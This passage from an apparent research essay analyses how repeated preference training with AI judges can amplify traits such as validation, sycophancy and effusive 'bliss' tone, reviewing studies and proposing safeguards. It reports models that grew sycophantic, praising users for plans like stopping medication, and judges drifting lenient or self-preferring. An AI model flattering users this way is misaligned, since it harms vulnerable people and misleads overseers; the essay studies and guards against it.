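The part in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when p equals q. The best p is where the slope of J is zero, which gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{q}{1-q}\; e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

Training therefore multiplies the odds of a validating reply by exp(Δ/β). This is the rule from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO, applied to two categories of reply.

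Suppose the model initially validates half the time and the gap is half of β. The odds of validating start at 1, and one round of training multiplies them by e^0.5, or 1.65, which raises the share to 62%. If the developer then collects new pairs and trains again with the same judge and the same reference, the optimal share stays at 62%, however many rounds follow. If the trained model instead becomes the reference for the next round, each round multiplies the odds by 1.65.

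| Round | Validating replies, original model as reference | Validating replies, previous round's model as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 2 | 62% | 73% |
| 3 | 62% | 82% |
| 4 | 62% | 88% |
| 5 | 62% | 92% |

Five rounds with a moving reference have the same optimum as one round with β a fifth as large. The penalty still limits how far the policy moves in each round, but no longer how far it moves in total. A model that validated 10% of the time at the start would reach 58% after five rounds.

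The preference behind this effect can be too small to notice. With β at 0.1, the gap is 0.05, and under the Bradley–Terry formula the judge would pick the validating reply about 51 times in 100. A validation study would need roughly 6,000 pairs to distinguish that rate from chance, and most of the studies described above used a few hundred items.

If the judge changes too, keeping the original reference fixed gives less protection. Suppose the gap grows by a fifth each round because the judge learns from the policy's increasingly validating replies. By round five, the best share is 74% with the fixed reference and 98% with a moving one.

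These figures rest on assumptions that real training often violates. Runs usually stop before reaching the optimum, which slows the growth. The gap may also shrink. For example, a judge with a five-point scale might eventually give every reply a 5, which leaves no preference to pass on. However, a judge that sees one conversation at a time can't detect that the policy now validates 92% of users, so it won't lower its scores because validation has become too common.

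As the share of validating replies rises, fewer pairs contain one validating reply and one of another kind. Two randomly drawn replies differ in this way half the time when the share is 50%, but 14% of the time when it is 92%. This would also slow the growth. But if the judge starts choosing the more emphatic of two validating replies, the policy's replies would become more extreme even though the share of validating replies hardly changed.

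### Judges that change along with the model

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) is an early study of how a model's judging can change when it is trained repeatedly on its own judgements. Llama 3 8B wrote replies to general requests and scored them out of 5. It then acted as a "meta-judge", comparing two of its own judgements of the same reply and choosing the more accurate one. All four rounds used DPO to train the model on pairs of replies, and the first two also trained it on pairs of judgements.

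After two rounds, the judge's average score had risen from 4.1 to over 4.7. The replies it scored came from the original model each time, so the judge had become more lenient. The meta-judge was probably the cause. When comparing two judgements, it initially chose the one that gave the higher score 63% of the time, and after one round of training it did so 98% of the time.

As the judge became more lenient, its scores bunched near the top of the scale, where it was less able to tell replies apart. A uniform rise in scores would not have changed which reply won, and leniency is not a value judgement about users. The problem was not visible in the benchmark results, where the model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 22.9% to 39.4% over the four rounds. The judge's agreement with human rankings also improved at first, but this didn't last into the later rounds.

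In earlier self-rewarding experiments, the judge model favoured longer replies, so replies grew longer with each round of training. Meta-Rewarding countered this by choosing the shortest of the top-scoring replies and rejecting the longest of the low-scoring ones. With this rule, the average length fell from 2,064 to 2,003 characters in the fourth round, whereas without it the average would have risen to 2,212. Researchers could detect and correct this bias because length is easy to measure. A growing preference for comforting users over challenging them would be much harder to detect.

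Yin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had Gemma 2 9B write the users' requests as well as write and rank the replies in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data*. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by Qwen2 72B, rose from 39% to 74% after one round and 86% after two. The team didn't track the model's values, but they did train Gemma on data from different combinations of writer and judge, which helps show where a model's preferences come from.

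| Who wrote the replies | Who ranked them | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | No training | 39% | 57% |
| Gemma | Gemma | 74% | 70% |
| Llama 3 8B | Gemma | 73% | 67% |
| Gemma | Llama 3 8B | 34% | 58% |
| Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B | 34% | 59% |

Changing the judge affected the results far more than changing the writer, which made little difference. Yin and colleagues conclude that good judging matters more than good writing. Gemma may well be the better judge, but the advantage of using it shrinks from nearly 40 points to about 10 after adjusting for length. Much of what the policy learned from its judge was therefore probably a preference about reply length. A policy could pick up a judge's values in the same way, even if another model wrote all the replies.

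That experiment used SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model. SimPO's objective does not penalize distance from the original model, so only the number and size of the updates limit how far the model can move from it.

Anthropic's 2024 post *Claude's Character* describes using self-labelling to train a model's character. Researchers listed traits they wanted the model to have, including warmth towards users and a reluctance to just tell people what they want to hear. Claude then generated messages relevant to each trait, wrote several replies to each message with the traits in view, and ranked its replies by how well they fitted the traits. Anthropic trained a preference model on those rankings. The method is a variant of Constitutional AI that uses traits in place of principles about harm.

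People chose the values in this procedure, and Anthropic says its researchers closely checked how each trait changed the model's behaviour. But the model interpreted those values. The reply that endorses the woman's break from her brother and the one that gently questions it could both count as warm, and Claude's ranking would decide which is warmer. The post doesn't report measurements that would show whether such interpretations drifted.

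There is some direct evidence that self-preference grows. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) cites Xu and colleagues (2024), who found that models favour their own outputs and that this bias becomes stronger in self-rewarding training. Part of that evidence comes from models revising their answers while in use, which doesn't change their weights. If the finding carries over to empathy, it would matter most where human and model replies are compared in the same pairs. A judge that increasingly prefers its own style of comfort would reject more of the counsellors' replies, which are the main examples of other ways to respond.

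### Following a trait from round to round

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of amplification. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. The team gave each model one of seven traits, then repeatedly trained it on its own outputs. The traits included sycophancy, hopelessness, misanthropy, a superstitious optimism called "lucky", and "bliss", an emotionally effusive, mystical tone. GPT-4o-mini scored each trait from 1 to 100 on replies to 12 test prompts. A run counted as amplification if, at any point from the fourth cycle on, the score was at least 15 points above that of the model that had just received the trait.

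In the first set of experiments, each new model started from the original weights and learned to imitate its predecessor's replies to everyday dilemmas. Traits mostly persisted or faded. This agrees with the formula above, because imitation involves no preference between replies. If the predecessor validates 60% of the time, a model that copies it should also validate about 60% of the time.

Traits occasionally grew under imitation, but the growth usually did not recur when the runs were repeated. When Roe and colleagues repeated such cases with the same trait-bearing model and new random seeds, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs. When they also retrained the trait-bearing model, the trait grew in 1 of 170. For sycophancy, the figures were 5 of 40 and 0 of 40.

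Growth usually damaged the text as well, and some models ended up producing almost nothing but emojis. Models that grew more sycophantic were an exception, staying fluent while praising users for plans such as stopping their medication.

Preference training gave different results. The team first used DPO on 100 pairs to introduce a trait into Qwen3 4B. In every later cycle, the chosen replies came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. This fixed rule, used instead of a judge, simulates users who always prefer the latest version. Each cycle used 40 to 160 pairs and started from the latest model, which also served as the reference.

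Under these conditions, "lucky" grew in every run with 80 or more pairs per cycle. Bliss also grew strongly, misanthropy moderately and general misalignment hardly at all. The growth began from a difference that the test could barely detect in the early cycles. Most of the models remained coherent according to GPT-4o-mini, but three of the "lucky" runs with many pairs and a low β became incoherent. Sentences became much shorter even in models that otherwise remained coherent.

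The bliss model is the most relevant to empathy. In one reply about panic, it wrote, "You're not broken. You're not failing. You're simply... human. And that is enough." It then added that it was holding space for the person even if they didn't answer. Many judges of empathy might give any one of these sentences a good score, but the model produced line after line of them, with nothing about what the person might do.

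Roe and colleagues then repeated the DPO experiment with one change, making each cycle start from the original model and use it as the reference. "Lucky" and misanthropy no longer grew. Even with 600 pairs per cycle and a learning rate that never fell, "lucky" rose only slightly and stopped rising after the second cycle. This roughly matches the fixed-reference column in the invented example, which rises once and then levels off.

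The experiment can't separate the effect of the starting point from that of the reference, because the team reset both together. In theory only the reference matters, since training that runs to completion ends at the same optimum wherever it starts. But training rarely runs to completion, so starting each round from the last model could also carry a trait forward. Carrying the weights forward isn't enough by itself. In a further test, Qwen3 4B trained repeatedly on its own documents without any reset, and no trait grew noticeably, so the contrast between chosen and rejected replies seems to be needed as well.

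These results may not apply to AI judges of empathy. The rule that newer replies always win pushes the model steadily in one direction, which a real judge might not do. The DPO tests covered a single small model and left out sycophancy, which the team names as a natural candidate for amplification because users may consistently prefer agreeable replies. The 15-point threshold could also miss the kind of modest, lasting shift that a fixed reference still allows.

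Other studies have found more growth than this one did. According to Yang and colleagues, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that political bias intensified over rounds of training even when they prevented model collapse, a general loss of quality and variety. That experiment trained GPT-2 on political articles it had generated itself, and the much newer models in Roe's imitation tests mostly didn't show this growth. Ren and colleagues (2024) proved that initial biases must grow in an idealized mathematical model of repeated learning, and they confirmed this for length bias in an experiment with DPO. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) retrained the reward model on fresh comparisons in each round. Bias rose quickly in the early rounds and much less in later ones, but quality also improved more slowly in the later rounds.

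### Two rounds of emotional support

The closest case in empathy training is *From Generic Empathy to Personalized Emotional Support*, which trains a model on revisions of its own replies over two rounds of DPO. The team first fine-tuned the model on ESConv. The model then wrote a reply, summarized the user's personality and emotional state, and used the summary to revise the reply. The team treated every revision as better than the first draft, without a separate comparison to check. Each round started from the previous round's model.

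The researchers wrote the principles for revising, but this procedure leaves the model to interpret them for each user. For example, a model told to take a user's personality into account might judge that an anxious person needs reassurance more than a plan, and it would then reward itself for every revision in that direction.

The team measured how satisfied people were with the resulting models. Fifty undergraduates talked to the models for at least eight turns and rated them on qualities such as empathy, helpfulness and engagement. Four graduate students chose between two models' replies at each turn of longer conversations. None of these people had supplied the training labels, and both groups favoured the models from the first and second rounds over the starting model. Because the raters took part in the conversations, their answers reflect perceived empathy.

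The researchers also ran several general tests after each round. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 52.7% for the starting model to 49.3% after the first round and was 49.6% after the second. The main results don't measure how often the replies comforted, challenged or advised people, or whether those proportions changed.

The data show hints of both narrowing and slowing. In the comparison of human, GPT-4 and self-revised replies described earlier, which began with the untrained Llama 3 8B, the team also measured the percentage of two-word sequences that were distinct. Between the first and second rounds, this fell from 95.7% to 83.0% when the chosen replies were the model's own revisions, from 93.5% to 84.1% when GPT-4 wrote them, and only from 93.7% to 92.8% when humans did. The phrasing seems to have narrowed when a model supplied the examples. But longer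 replies also repeat more word pairs, and in the main experiment the wording became slightly more varied.

First drafts and revisions also became more alike with each round, which left less for the model to learn in the next. This naturally slows the process, but it may not be reassuring, because it happens when the model's first drafts already match its own idea of a good reply and its judgement has had its full effect.

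The closest evidence of changing values is the rise in praise during RLVER's training. But that was a single reinforcement learning run, and the pattern could be quite different over repeated rounds in which the judge also changes.

### Safeguards

Keeping the original model as the reference is the best-supported safeguard, since it follows from the theory and fits Roe's results. But it also limits improvement, because the multiplication that amplifies a leaning also amplifies gains. Developers move the reference, or start each round from the last model, so that gains accumulate. A possible compromise is to return to the original after a few rounds. Roe and colleagues recommend limiting the number of DPO cycles that build directly on one another. They also suggest alternating DPO with imitation of a fixed, curated set of replies, though they haven't tested this.

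As the invented example showed, a fixed reference doesn't help when the judge drifts, so the judge needs an anchor too. Developers could freeze it, but the policy may eventually write replies unlike any on which people have checked the judge. If they retrain the judge for that reason, they can have every version score the same set of old replies. Meta-Rewarding found the leniency this way. For empathy, the set should contain pairs such as a validating and a challenging reply of similar quality, because the judge's preference between the two could reverse while its average score stayed constant.

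Fresh human labels can supply information that the loop lacks, but adding some may only slow the growth in the share of validating replies. Suppose half the reward in the invented example came from people who had no preference between validating and challenging replies. The combined gap would be half as large, but with a moving reference the share would still reach 78% after five rounds. To hold it at 50%, people would have to prefer challenging replies as strongly as the judge prefers validating ones. People labelling single conversations would have little reason to do that because, like an AI judge, they can't see the policy's overall proportions.

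It also matters who gives the labels and when, because regular users may come to like what the model already does. Roe and colleagues cite research by Qiu and colleagues (2025) on a loop in which a model's beliefs influence its users, whose writing then carries those beliefs into the next model's training data. Labels from users influenced in this way would confirm the model's drift.

Developers can also keep human-written text in the training data. Yang and colleagues report evidence that collapse is less likely when synthetic data supplements real data than when it replaces it, although the supporting analysis used simple linear models. But the political-bias experiment suggests that preventing collapse doesn't necessarily prevent a shift in values.

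A panel of judges could share a bias toward validation, just as it can share other errors. Changing the judge may be more useful as a diagnostic. If training the same model on labels from two different judges produces noticeably different amounts of advice or agreement, those differences come from the judges, and a developer can decide which to accept before running further rounds.

All of these measures are easier to manage if the developer directly tests what is changing. The developer could write a few hundred messages on which reasonable people disagree, including versions set in different cultures, and keep them out of training. After each round, people who don't know which model wrote a reply would mark whether it validates, challenges or advises. With 200 messages, the margin of error on the difference between two models is just under 10 points, which is small enough to detect the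 move from 50% to 62% in the first round. The comparison should always include the original model, because changes too small to notice in any one round can add up.

Such a test can show that a model has changed, but not whether the change is desirable. A model that used to hurry people towards solutions may need to comfort them more, so its developers might have wanted a rise from 50% to 62%. Someone has to decide in advance how much change is too much, preferably with help from counsellors and the people who will use the model.
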